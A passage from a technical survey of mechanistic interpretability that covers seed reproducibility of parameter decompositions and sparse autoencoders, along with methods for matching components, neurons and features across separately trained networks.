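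They also decomposed the model on each prompt separately. Of the 77 pieces from the joint run, 69 had a strong match in at least one of the single-prompt runs. Of those, 18 matched only in the numpy run, 19 only in the pandas run and 32 in both. This is a slightly harder test than changing the seed, because the inputs change as well.

But two prompts of three tokens give each matrix at most six different inputs, which is little data for separating mechanisms. The same prompts activate 1,708 pieces in the full VPD decomposition. If two mechanisms in one matrix always act together in constant proportion on these inputs, tPD can merge them into a single piece. tPD's better reproducibility may therefore come partly from a coarser description, and it gives little reason to expect the same agreement on a broad range of text.

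### Seed studies of sparse autoencoders

Researchers have studied seed dependence in much more detail for sparse autoencoders. Their results show what can cause disagreement and how to test for it, but we can't infer from them how consistent VPD is, because sparse autoencoders decompose activations rather than parameters.

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same match by read direction and by write direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both. On one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their features. On a layer of the much larger Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, they shared 30%. When nine autoencoders were trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unmatched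 features still had clear meanings, so a feature can be interpretable without being reproducible.

Paulo and Belrose cite earlier work by Leask and others, which found that over 90% of features were shared between seeds on GPT-2. Those autoencoders were smaller and used a ReLU with a sparsity penalty, whereas most of the newer ones kept a fixed number of the strongest features. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that the older design was more consistent, and that agreement between seeds fell as they added features and rose with longer training. They conclude that a dictionary of features is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

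Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at individual features instead of averages. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, varying only the random start, and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other runs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them, but few features were near that average. About half reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth, the unstable features, in at most 5%. With 10 billion tokens of training, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%.

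Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones. They found this even when removing four unstable features for every stable one, to compensate for unstable features being active less often. Many unstable features responded to word fragments or punctuation.

Gerasimov and colleagues then tested whether the unstable features at least covered the same region of activation space in every run. The main directions among one run's unstable features accounted for another run's unstable features almost as well as the other run's own main directions did. However, the region has an effective size of roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and two regions that large would overlap considerably by chance.

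A synthetic test with 100 known features in 32 dimensions gives cleaner evidence. Of these features, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 were confined to a single plane. Across seeds, the autoencoders found the 80 almost perfectly, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In further tests, the regions those features covered agreed better than chance. The runs found the plane but divided it into features differently. Gerasimov and colleagues say this shows one way instability can arise, but does not prove that every unstable feature in a language model arises that way.

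### Two explanations for low agreement

VPD's low scores could mean that it doesn't work well enough yet. Its decompositions fail badly under a long adversarial search, so the five runs may be imperfect approximations to one correct answer. Vigouroux and Sharkey list several faults that could cause low scores: a run may stop before it has converged, its vectors may drift, or it may find mechanisms that give the right output in a different way from the network. The toy networks offer some support for this explanation, because SPD's results on those with several layers depended on the seed even though their input matrices have a known split.

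Bushnaq and colleagues suggest another explanation. Networks seem to learn well partly because many different weight settings work equally well, and they think it quite possible that a network also has a whole space of equally good decompositions. They are uncertain how much to emphasize agreement across seeds, and think mechanistic faithfulness is probably closer to what a method should achieve.

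There is a gap in this argument, because a decomposition starts from weights that are already fixed. That many networks could do the same job does not by itself mean that one network divides into parts in many ways. But we can connect the two. Suppose that moving the weights along some direction $D$, by any amount up to its full length either way, leaves the output unchanged. We can then add $D$ to one piece $P$ and subtract it from another piece $Q$:

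$$P+Q=(P+D)+(Q-D).$$

Suppose we add a matrix $D$ to one piece, $P$, and subtract it from another, $Q$, where $D$ has no effect on the network's output. The sum of the pieces stays the same. If we multiply the pieces by masks $m_P$ and $m_Q$, the masked sum changes by $(m_P-m_Q)D$, which doesn't affect the output either. As long as the altered pieces still have rank one, both decompositions pass the removal test equally well and are equally sparse. A network with many such harmless directions could therefore have many faithful decompositions, with cosine similarities well below 1 between corresponding pieces.

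Cao and colleagues also hold that a weight matrix can be decomposed in many ways, and they use ASPD's link to activation features to narrow the choice. But those features come from a kind of sparse autoencoder whose results Gerasimov and colleagues found to depend on the random seed. ASPD could therefore replace some of the ambiguity in the weights with ambiguity in the autoencoder's dictionary of features.

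Both explanations may be partly right, and several experiments would help to separate them:

- Improve the decompositions and see whether agreement rises. If runs that withstand 160 or 320 steps of adversarial search agree much better than today's, the low scores were largely a fault of the method. If agreement levels off while robustness keeps improving, the case for many valid answers gets stronger.
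- Pair pieces across two runs, delete each from the original weights, and compare how the predictions change. If a pair with a cosine of 0.5 has the same effect on every text, the pieces probably differ only in directions that the network ignores. This is easy to do because both runs describe the same network, so nothing needs aligning.
- Test the unmatched pieces as groups. If their sums or the spaces they cover agree across runs, the runs have found the same blocks and split them differently.
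- Decompose a network that contains both parts with a unique split and a block with many, as in the synthetic test above. A good method should reproduce the former every time and vary only within the block.

A further control would be to run VPD on a network with random weights, to measure how much agreement the method produces when the network has learned nothing. The untrained pieces in the table show only how much agreement there is before the decomposition begins. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, though automatic interpretability scores could still be high.

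### Using the ceiling

Whichever explanation is right, poor agreement between decompositions of the same network limits how closely components from different networks can be expected to match, but the remedy differs. If the method is at fault, researchers should improve it before comparing networks. If many decompositions are valid, better training won't help, and researchers should compare blocks or the effects of deletions instead of single components.

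Suppose whole pieces from two networks scored 0.25 out of a maximum of 1. This would be close to the best possible result if decomposing the same network twice gave a score of only 0.28 and untrained pieces scored 0.01. The ceiling set by repeat decomposition has to be measured with the same unit and scoring method, since VPD's figures range from 0.28 to 0.52 depending on what is compared. It also has to be measured on both networks, because one may decompose more consistently than the other.

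An average ceiling is crude if some components recur reliably and others never do. Researchers could decompose each network several times, keep the components that reappear in most runs, and look for only those in the other network. A failed match is much more informative for a component that VPD finds in every run than for one it found once. This approach requires several decompositions per network, and the result covers only the stable components. For sparse autoencoders, the features left out would mostly be unimportant, but nobody appears to have shown the same for parameter components.

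## How can components be matched between networks with different weights or architectures?

No published study appears to match parameter components between separately trained networks, so the methods have to come from work on neurons, attention heads and activation features. Nobody has shown how well these methods carry over to parameter components. The methods would compare components by their weights, by the inputs on which they matter, by the effects of removing them, or by their links to other components.

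### Same function, different weights

Suppose a network has two ReLU neurons. One reads the first input with weight 2 and adds 3 times its value to the output. The other reads the second input with weight 1 and adds 5 times its value. We can list the neurons in the opposite order. We can also double the first neuron's reading weight to 4 and halve its output weight to 1.5. Every output stays the same, but the input matrix changes from $W_A$ to $W_B$:

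$$W_A=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_B=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\4&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The cosine between these two matrices is 0, although the networks are identical in everything they do. Researchers call such changes symmetries.

A transformer has many more of them. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, and Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, work them out for each part of the architecture:

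| Part of the network | Changes that leave the output alone | Component vectors affected |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Rotating or rescaling the whole stream | Every vector that reads from or writes to the stream |
| Attention heads | Reordering the heads of a layer | The slices of a vector that belong to each head |
| Queries and keys of one head | Multiplying queries by an invertible matrix $M$ and keys by its inverse transpose | Write vectors of query and key pieces |
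| Values and outputs of one head | Multiplying values by an invertible matrix and undoing it in the output matrix | Write vectors of value pieces, read vectors of output pieces |
| MLP neurons | Reordering them, and in some designs rescaling them | Write vectors of input pieces, read vectors of output pieces |

Many models remove part of this freedom by rotating each token's queries and keys to mark its position, as $R_\tau$ does in the earlier attention score. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that $M$ cannot be an arbitrary rotation in these models, though one can still scale a head's queries up and its keys down. The freedom in the values and outputs does not depend on how the model encodes position.

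Normalisation restricts how the residual stream can be rotated without changing what the network computes. Before each layer reads the stream, a normalisation step divides it by its overall size and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain. Rotating the stream mixes the coordinates, so the gains no longer apply to the right ones. Sweeney (2026) proves in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that, with the common RMSNorm design and gains that distinguish the coordinates, the only rotations or reflections still allowed are reorderings and sign flips. Li and Shen make all rotations possible again by folding the gains into the next weight matrix. Comparing components this way means first multiplying each entry of a read vector by the matching gain.

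Every piece of an attention or MLP matrix has one vector in the residual stream and one in a space inside the head or the MLP. A single map between two residual streams therefore aligns only the first vector. Aligning the second requires a separate map for each head or MLP layer.

### Comparing weights after alignment

These symmetries interest people who want to merge networks by averaging their weights, which works badly if neuron 17 of one network does the job of neuron 203 in the other. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) reorders the neurons of one network to resemble the other's. For layer $\ell$ it computes the table of scores

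$$S_\ell=W^A_\ell P_{\ell-1}(W^B_\ell)^\top+(W^A_{\ell+1})^\top P_{\ell+1}W^B_{\ell+1},$$

where each $P$ is the current reordering of a layer of network B. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ measures how well neuron $i$ of A and neuron $j$ of B agree in the weights coming in (the first term) and going out (the second). The algorithm picks the pairing with the highest total score, moves to another layer at random, and repeats until nothing changes. It has to go round repeatedly because each layer's scores depend on the order of its neighbours, and Theus and colleagues note that the joint problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves large cases exactly in reasonable time.

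Reordering coordinates is not enough to match residual streams between transformers. Sweeney tried reordering and sign flips on language models from separate pretraining runs, including Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. On held-out text, the best such map predicted one model's activations from another's less accurately than guessing their average. Only 0.5% to 3.1% of the coordinates had stable partners.

For the stream, then, we need a map that can mix coordinates. Run both networks on the same text and let $a_t$ and $b_t$ be their activations at token $t$. The best rotation $Q$ minimises

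$$\sum_t\|Qa_t-b_t\|^2,$$

and has an exact solution. If $\sum_t b_ta_t^\top$ has the singular value decomposition $LSR^\top$, then $Q=LR^\top$. Theus and colleagues fit the same kind of rotation to the weights that touch the stream, which requires no text. A general linear map can also stretch and skew the space, but for a stream of 768 numbers it has 589,824 adjustable entries, so it can fit accidents of the sample as well as real correspondences.

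The map for activations also tells us how to carry components across. If activations go from $x$ to $Qx$, a write vector $U$ becomes $QU$, because it is added to the activations. A read vector $V$ must still produce the same number as before, so it becomes $Q^{-\top}V$, the inverse transpose applied to $V$:

$$(Q^{-\top}V)^\top(Qx)=V^\top Q^{-1}Qx=V^\top x.$$

For a rotation, the inverse transpose is $Q$ itself, so read and write vectors transform in the same way. For other maps, they can transform very differently. Suppose $Q$ stretches the first coordinate tenfold, so the input $(3,4)$ becomes $(30,4)$. A read vector $(1,1)$ gave $3+4=7$ on the original input, so it should become $(0.1,1)$, which also gives $3+4=7$ on the new one. Transforming it like a write vector would produce $(10,1)$, which gives 304. The cosine similarity between the correct and incorrect vectors is only 0.2, so this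 mistake could hide a perfect match.

With one map $Q_{\text{in}}$ for the space a matrix reads from and another, $Q_{\text{out}}$, for the space it writes to, the similarity of piece $a$ in network A and piece $b$ in network B is

$$s(a,b)=\cos(Q_{\text{out}}U_a,\,U_b)\;\cos(Q_{\text{in}}^{-\top}V_a,\,V_b).$$

The arbitrary signs of a piece's two vectors cancel in this product, but anyone who compares write vectors or read vectors separately should ignore the sign. Sweeney scrambled the coordinates of models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using a known reordering with random sign flips, and then tried to recover the reordering from activations. Matching on absolute similarity recovered all of it, while matching on signed similarity recovered just under half because it missed every coordinate whose sign had flipped.

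A cosine also gives every direction equal weight, even directions in which the activations hardly vary. To compare attention heads within their language model, Bushnaq and colleagues scaled each direction by how much the activations vary along it. If we apply the same scaling to two read vectors, the cosine becomes the correlation between their inner activations, $V_a^\top a_t$ and $V_b^\top b_t$, across the text. Inner activations are single numbers, so we can correlate them between any two networks without an alignment map. A high correlation shows that two pieces respond to the same thing, but they may write different things.

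Imperfect alignment lowers the scores between networks, but two decompositions of one network need no alignment, so the reproducibility ceiling from the previous section would be slightly too high. A fairer ceiling would come from using known symmetries to scramble a copy of the network, decomposing the copy with a new seed, and running the whole procedure on it, including fitting the map. The true correspondence between the two sets of coordinates would be known, so any error in the map would be visible.

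### Comparing when components matter

Causal importance is also a single number for each component and token, so it needs no alignment map either. Suppose we run two networks on the same million tokens. Component A, in the first network, is important on 1,000 of them, component B, in the second, on 1,200, and both are important on 800. The number of tokens on which at least one is important is $1{,}000+1{,}200-800=1{,}400$, so the overlap is

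$$J=\frac{800}{1{,}400}\approx0.57.$$

If the two were unrelated, we would expect them to share $1{,}000\times1{,}200/1{,}000{,}000=1.2$ tokens. An overlap of 800 is obviously not a coincidence.

The same score is much weaker evidence of a match when components are in use nearly all the time. For example, the query component that matters on 96.7% of tokens would have an overlap of about 0.94 with an unrelated component that is equally common. Correlating the two components' on-off records corrects for this, giving 0.73 for the rare pair above and 0 for two unrelated common components.

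Two pieces can also overlap more than chance predicts without sharing a mechanism, because different pieces of one network can matter on many of the same tokens. Cao and colleagues measured this overlap within single weight matrices. In Gemma-2-2b, pairs of VPD pieces overlapped by 0.44 on average, excluding very rare and very common pieces, and pairs of ASPD pieces by 0.03. VPD did poorly on that model in general, so 0.44 may not be typical of VPD. An overlap of 0.57 between two networks would be striking against a baseline of 0.03 but barely stands out against 0.44.

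Successive steps of one circuit cause a similar problem. If an early component detects a female name and a later one uses that information to make "her" a more likely prediction, both may matter on exactly the same tokens. Matching components by the tokens on which they matter could then pair the detector in one network with the later step in the other.

The scores also depend on how each network was decomposed, because a stronger importance penalty makes components appear important on fewer tokens. If a stronger penalty had cut B's 1,200 tokens to 600, all of them among A's 1,000, the overlap could not exceed 0.6 even if the two components did the same job. Comparing the inner activations as well would help, because the importance predictor doesn't affect them directly.

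### Comparing what removal does

Two components can matter on the same tokens and do different things there. To find out, we can delete each one from its own network and record how the predictions change. For component $a$, text position $t$ and possible next token $v$, let

$$\Delta_a(t,v)=\log p_{\text{without }a}(v\mid t)-\log p(v\mid t).$$

Here is an invented example for the text "The princess lost", with one component from network A and two candidates from network B:

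| Next token | Deleting $a$ from A | Deleting $b$ from B | Deleting $c$ from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| her | −2.0 | −1.5 | +0.1 |
| his | +0.6 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| the | +0.3 | +0.3 | −1.2 |

All three components might be important on this text. But the change caused by deleting $a$ has a cosine of nearly 1 with the change caused by deleting $b$, and −0.24 with the change caused by deleting $c$. In practice one would compare the changes over many texts, since deleting two different components can have similar effects on one sentence by chance.

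If network B has a backup for $b$, deleting $b$ changes little, even if $b$ does the same job as $a$. Researchers could check for this by deleting each component while randomly weakening others marked as unneeded, as SPD does in training. They would have to treat both networks the same way.

Networks with different vocabularies can be compared on the tokens they share. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) uses a quicker method to do this for autoencoder features in models of 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The method multiplies each feature's direction by the model's unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream into a score for every token, and compares the scores on 42,284 tokens that both models have. The same calculation would work for any component that writes to the residual stream. But it ignores what later layers do with the component's output, so deleting early components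 would be more informative.

We could compare components more finely by their effects inside the network. Cao and colleagues define a component's effect on a later activation feature as the change in that feature when the component's contribution is set to zero. To compare these effects between networks, we would first have to know which features correspond, which is as difficult as matching components.

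Deletions also take more computation than comparing importances. Testing every live component of the four-layer language model takes 9,972 extra runs on each text, and two networks of that size have about 99 million possible pairs. It makes sense to compare importances first, shortlist possible partners for each component, and run deletions only for the shortlisted components.

### Comparing connections

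A component can also be identified by what it reads from and what reads from it. Cao and colleagues score the link from an earlier component $c_1$ to a later one $c_2$ as

$$\text{Interact}(c_1,c_2)=\mathbb E\big[g_{c_2}\,e_{c_1}\big]\;U_{c_1}^\top V_{c_2},$$

where $e_{c_1}$ is the amount that $c_1$ writes at a given token (its importance times its inner activation) and $g_{c_2}$ is the importance of $c_2$. The average asks whether the two are in use on the same tokens, and the product $U_{c_1}^\top V_{c_2}$ asks whether $c_2$ reads the direction that $c_1$ writes. They built this score to trace circuits within one network, but it has a useful property for comparing two. Changing the coordinates turns $U$ into $QU$ and $V$ into $Q^{-\top}V$, which leaves the product as it was:

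$$(QU)^\top(Q^{-\top}V)=U^\top V.$$

So we can compare the pattern of links without aligning the networks. Suppose network A has a link of strength 5 from $a$ to $b$ and one of strength 2 from $b$ to $c$. Network B has a link of strength 5 from $r$ to $p$ and one of strength 2 from $p$ to $q$. We score a pairing by multiplying the strengths of corresponding links and adding the products. Pairing $a$ with $r$, $b$ with $p$ and $c$ with $q$ scores $25+4=29$, and the other five pairings each score 10 or less.

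This is a graph matching problem. No known fast method always finds the best match for large graphs, so comparing thousands of components would need an approximation. One option is to start with a few pairs that match well on other grounds, look for components with similar links to those pairs, and repeat the search from the new matches.

Query and key components need a separate score because neither takes the other's output as input. Their link in head $h$ is the product $(U_Q^h)^\top R_\tau U_K^h$, from the attention score described earlier. Symmetries inside the head leave this product unchanged, so it avoids the drift that Vigouroux and Sharkey saw in the write vectors of these matrices. Theus and colleagues use the same fact to pair whole heads, comparing their query-key matrix products and their value-output matrix products. For mechanisms spread over several heads, such as the previous-token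 mechanism, it would be safer to compare the links across a whole layer.

Wiring alone can't identify a component if many circuits have the same shape. For example, the numpy and pandas pieces that Vigouroux and Sharkey edited each turn a library's name into its usual abbreviation. It might not be possible to tell them apart from an unlabeled graph, but it would be from the texts on which they matter. MLP layers pose another problem, because a neuron's activation function sits between the component that writes to the neuron and the one that reads from it. The score treats this link as linear, and Bushnaq and colleagues warn that links of this general kind do not fully explain how a network computes its output.

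### Choosing partners

All four comparisons produce a table of scores, with a row for each component of one network and a column for each component of the other. We still have to decide who goes with whom. Take these scores for three components in each network:

| | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| $b$ | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| $c$ | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A greedy method takes the highest score first, which pairs $a$ with $x$ at 0.9. The highest score still available is 0.7, for $c$ and $z$. That leaves $b$ with $y$ at 0.1, for a total of 1.7. Pairing $a$ with $y$ and $b$ with $x$ instead, while keeping $c$ with $z$, raises the total to $0.8+0.8+0.7=2.3$, the best possible.

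Three components have only six possible pairings, so we can try them all, but ten have over 3.6 million. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total without trying every one. *Model Merging* (2026) explains that the algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the number of items, and that researchers already use it to pair neurons by their activations.

The matching with the highest total score can be wrong. If $a$ and $x$ are the same mechanism, the Hungarian algorithm has separated them to give $b$ a better match. It also matches as many components as it can, including those with no counterpart. We can instead leave components unmatched unless a pair scores above a minimum set from the chance baseline. When the best and second-best totals are close, we should have little confidence in the individual pairs.

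One-to-one matching also fails when two decompositions divide the same computation differently. In the earlier case of eight circuits combined into one piece, the Hungarian algorithm would pair the combined piece with one circuit and count the other seven as missing. If the combined piece matters on 800 tokens and each circuit on a different 100 of them, comparing the tokens doesn't help either, since each circuit's overlap with the combined piece is only $100/800\approx0.13$. But each circuit's tokens all lie within the combined piece's 800, and the sum of the eight circuits has a cosine of 1 with the combined piece. Both would be good signs that one component should match many.

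Optimal transport allows one-to-many matches. It gives every component a fixed amount of weight, then distributes the weight of one network's components among those of the other to minimise the average dissimilarity between matched components. The combined piece could then send an eighth of its weight to each circuit. Theus and colleagues applied this kind of soft matching to neurons and found that it can improve merged networks. Optimal transport can also use links in place of direct similarities, by penalising any distribution that fails to preserve them. Matching one component to several makes it easier to find a match by chance, so a one-to-many match should beat a baseline that is also allowed to match this way.

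### Different tokenisers, widths and depths

Comparing components' use and effects requires running both networks on the same text, but two language models may divide that text into different tokens. For example, one may treat "1989" as a single token while the other splits it into "198" and "9". *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) steps through both token sequences and extends a window in each until the two windows contain the same text. This method aligned 992 of 1,000 texts for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, two language models from different companies.

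A component's importance can vary across the tokens in a window, so a comparison needs a rule for scoring it over the whole window. Using only the last token would miss a component that matters on "198" but not on "9". Taking the highest importance anywhere in the window avoids this, but it gives components in the model with more tokens more chances to count as important. A comparison could apply both rules and keep only the matches that appear under both.

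Networks of different widths have no invertible map between their residual streams, but the narrower stream can fit inside the wider one. Theus and colleagues map it there with a rectangular matrix $Q$ whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, so $Q^\top Q$ is the identity. The narrower network's read vectors $V$ become $QV$, and its write vectors $U$ become $QU$. A read vector still gives the same number, since $(QV)^\top(Qx)=V^\top x$. The wider network may also use directions outside the image of $Q$, and components that work there would have no possible match in weights, though they could still match in use or effect.

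When two networks have different depths, layer 2 in one may not correspond to layer 2 in the other. A four-layer model might do in one layer what a 12-layer model does in three. It would be better to let components match across all layers, then check whether the matched components appear in roughly the same order in both networks. A direct link from $a$ to $c$ in the shallow network may also correspond to a path through $b$ in the deep one, so comparing the total effect of $a$ on $c$ along all paths would be fairer than comparing single links.

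The two-layer and three-layer toy networks that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed with SPD would be a good first test. Each function belongs to a numbered input, so we would know which groups of components ought to match before we tried any method.

Some architectures lack whole types of matrix. State-space models, for example, carry a running summary from one token to the next and have no queries or keys. A transformer's attention components therefore have no counterpart there whose weights we could compare, although a state-space model may reach the same result in another way. Components that read from or write to the residual stream are more promising. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) rotated the activations of five language models, one of them a state-space model, into a common space. At the final layer, a text's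 activations in one model identified the same text in another with an accuracy of 0.91 to 0.93. The alignment failed on mathematical and logical notation, and in the middle layers, which contain many of the components we would want to compare.

Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position in an image. We could write each layer's filters as one matrix, and each rank-one piece of it would read a pattern from a small patch and write to a combination of channels. According to *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026), the first direct attempt to match independently trained networks paired neurons in convolutional networks. Matching components between two image classifiers would work much as it does for language models, with image positions in place of tokens. But an image classifier and a language model share no inputs or outputs, so we couldn't directly compare the use and effect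 of their components. Bushnaq and colleagues list vision models among those they still want to decompose with VPD.

### Decomposing two networks together

One could also decompose two networks together instead of decomposing them separately and matching the results. No published method appears to do this for parameter components. Cao and colleagues suggest something close, jointly decomposing a base model and its fine-tuned version to find which mechanisms changed, but they leave it for future work.

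A method of this kind exists for activations. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one sparse autoencoder on four language models of about a billion parameters each, from different families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share a numbered list of features. For each stretch of text, the method puts the encoders' scores on the same scale, adds them up, and makes the features with the highest totals active in every model. Each decoder must reconstruct its model's activations from these features, and also from the other models' feature values. The shared autoencoder explained 96.6% as much variance as four separate autoencoders. Its features also correlated between models 1.8 times as strongly as features from separate autoencoders matched afterwards.

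Parameter components could be paired across two networks, with a single causal importance for each pair. Each network's components would still have to add up to its own weights and pass its own removal test. Each network would also need unpaired components for anything the other lacks.

The importance penalty would then decide what counts as shared, and it could easily decide wrongly. Suppose a private piece costs 1 for every token on which it matters, and a shared pair costs $\lambda$. Component A, which matters on 1,000 tokens, and component B, which matters on 1,200, cost 2,200 if they stay private. As a shared pair they have to be marked important on all 1,400 tokens where either one matters, which costs $1{,}400\lambda$. Training prefers to share them when

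$$\lambda<\frac{2{,}200}{1{,}400}\approx1.57,$$

or in general when $\lambda<1+J$, where $J$ is the overlap defined earlier. At $\lambda=1$, any two pieces that have even one token in common are cheaper as a pair, so the method would report shared components everywhere. At $\lambda=2$, sharing never saves anything. Whoever runs the method would in effect be choosing the overlap at which two pieces count as one, and they should say so.

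Ognev and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they tested an earlier method, SPARC. Its features correlated more strongly between models than SharedSAE's when the active features were selected jointly for all the models, but less strongly when they were selected separately for each model. Joint selection makes the same features active on the same text, so part of the agreement comes from the procedure. To guard against this, Ognev and colleagues used a single randomly chosen model to select the features in half of the training steps. A joint parameter decomposition could similarly predict the shared importances from one network's activations at a time, then check whether the two networks' predictions agree.

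Joint training might also reduce the disagreement between decomposition seeds, because both networks would be divided in the same run. This would only help where the pieces are used on different inputs. If a block of rank two matters on every token, a shared importance doesn't determine how to split it, so the two networks could still split it differently. It might help to borrow another idea from SharedSAE and feed the inner activations of network A's pieces into the write vectors of network B's, while requiring B's matrix to give nearly the right output. The pieces would then have to read corresponding directions as well as matter on the same text. But this would also push the networks' pieces towards each other during training, so any resemblance would need testing on something the training had not rewarded, such as the effects of deleting the pieces.

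## What have comparisons of neurons, features and circuits found?

Researchers have tried many of these matching methods on neurons, dictionary features, circuits and attention heads. Some found that networks share about one in a hundred neurons, while others found a single algorithm in every network they compared. Much of this difference comes from what they counted as a match.

### Neurons across training seeds

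Li and colleagues compared neurons across image classifiers in 2015. Nine years later, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared neurons across five GPT-2 medium models that differed only in their training seed. Models this similar should be the most likely to share neurons, so the amount of sharing found should be a rough upper limit for networks that differ in more than the seed.

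They ran the copies on 100 million tokens and, for each neuron in one copy, looked for the neuron in each other copy whose activations correlated with it most. The best of 98,304 candidates will always correlate a little, so they subtracted a baseline. They mixed each layer's neurons at random, much as if they had rotated the layer's coordinates, and repeated the search among the mixtures. A neuron's excess correlation is

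$$\varrho_i=\frac14\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j\rho^{m}_{ij}-\max_j\bar\rho^{m}_{ij}\Big),$$

where $\rho^m_{ij}$ is the correlation of neuron $i$ with neuron $j$ of copy $m$, and $\bar\rho^m_{ij}$ is its correlation with mixture $j$.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, though they say no threshold is principled. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 neurons met this threshold, about 1.3% of the total. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. They suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but Pythia-160M is close in size to GPT-2 small and has less than a third of its share.

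The excess is measured against random mixtures of neurons, so it can miss a feature that both copies have. Suppose a neuron in one copy responds to French text, and a second copy represents French just as well along a direction that combines 50 neurons. The second copy's best single neuron may do no better than a random mixture, and the excess would then be close to zero. The 1.3% therefore measures how often two networks both give a feature its own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues take the result as more evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for most of what a network does.

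The neurons that did recur were usually easy to interpret. Eighteen letters of the alphabet have a universal neuron that responds to the letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Others respond to a particular previous token, to the position in the text, or to a topic such as medicine. Many have near duplicates within the same network, including 105 neurons that respond to the start of a text. A one-to-one matching would have to pair these more or less arbitrarily. Few of the duplicates have the same weights, so they may respond differently to rarer inputs.

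The copies agreed much better on roughly where different kinds of neurons appear. From about halfway through each network, neurons that raise the probability of a set of related tokens, such as years, become increasingly common. Near the end, neurons that lower such probabilities outnumber them. All five copies of GPT-2 medium showed this pattern, which doesn't require individual neurons to match across copies.

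Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five copies of GPT-2 small through training. They applied the threshold to one pair of copies at a time and averaged the shares:

| Training steps | Excess above 0.6 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.00% | 4.74% | 9.58% |
| 200,000 | 2.35% | 5.56% | 10.99% |
| 300,000 | 2.41% | 5.71% | 11.33% |

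Over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. But lowering the threshold for counting a neuron as universal from 0.6 to 0.4 raises the share of universal neurons almost fivefold, a far larger increase than 200,000 steps of training produce.

Nandan and colleagues also found that zeroing all the universal neurons changed GPT-2's predictions a great deal, while zeroing all the others changed them very little. Taken literally, this means one could switch off about 94% of the neurons with almost no effect, which is surprising enough to need an independent check. If the result holds up, the neurons that recur are also the ones that matter most, and a low percentage of universal neurons would understate how much the copies have in common.

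### Features across language models

Sparse autoencoders extract features that need not correspond to single neurons. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders from pairs of models in the same family, such as Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They paired each feature with the feature in the other model whose activations correlated most strongly with its own, so both models had to use the same tokeniser.

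They then asked whether the paired features are arranged alike in the two models. Their main measure, SVCCA, drops the directions in which the features vary least, then finds combinations of coordinates in each space that rise and fall together across the paired features. The score is the average of the resulting correlations, and rotating either space doesn't change it. For layer 11 of the smaller Gemma and layer 21 of the larger one, the score was 0.70. When they shuffled the pairs at random, it fell to 0.009.

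The scores cover only the pairs left after filtering, typically about 20%, so they don't mean that the models share 70% of their features. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, pairs with no keyword in common among their top five tokens, and pairs in which several features had the same partner. They report that the first of these filters raised the scores significantly. Randomly shuffling the remaining pairs shows that the pairing clearly carries information, but this test doesn't cover the 80% or so that were dropped.

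A second measure gave a weaker result. It correlates the distances between all pairs of features in one model with the corresponding distances in the other. The correlation was 0.195 for the same two layers, against 0.0004 when the matches were shuffled. Features can also match well individually without being arranged similarly in the two models. Some sets of matches had an average activation correlation of 0.6 but an SVCCA score of only 0.03.

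Similarity scores are harder to interpret for small groups of features, because randomly shuffled pairs can also score higher. For 24 features about emotions in two Pythia models, SVCCA was 0.83, but shuffled pairs scored 0.15, three times as much as for a group of 228 features. In two Gemma models, 21 features about countries scored 0.39 and shuffled pairs scored 0.17, a difference that Lan and colleagues could not distinguish from chance.

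A crosscoder avoids the matching step by learning one dictionary for two models. Each feature has a single activation value and one write vector per model. A feature counts as shared if both vectors are long, and as private to one model if the other model's vector is close to zero. In the original design, the sparsity penalty is the activation multiplied by the total length of the two vectors, which can hide shared features and make the models look more different than they are. A shared feature with activation 2 and a vector of length 1 in each model has a penalty of $2\times(1+1)=4$. Two private features, one in each model, with the same activation and vector length have a total penalty of $2+2=4$, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature. It can also shrink a model's vector to zero when the concept is present but weak in that model.

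In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to compare transformers with a different architecture, the state-space model Mamba, and report that most features are similar in the two. They also found that Mamba's induction circuits, which copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, have a structure analogous to those in transformers. One difference is that Mamba writes information about a token into its running summary at the next position.

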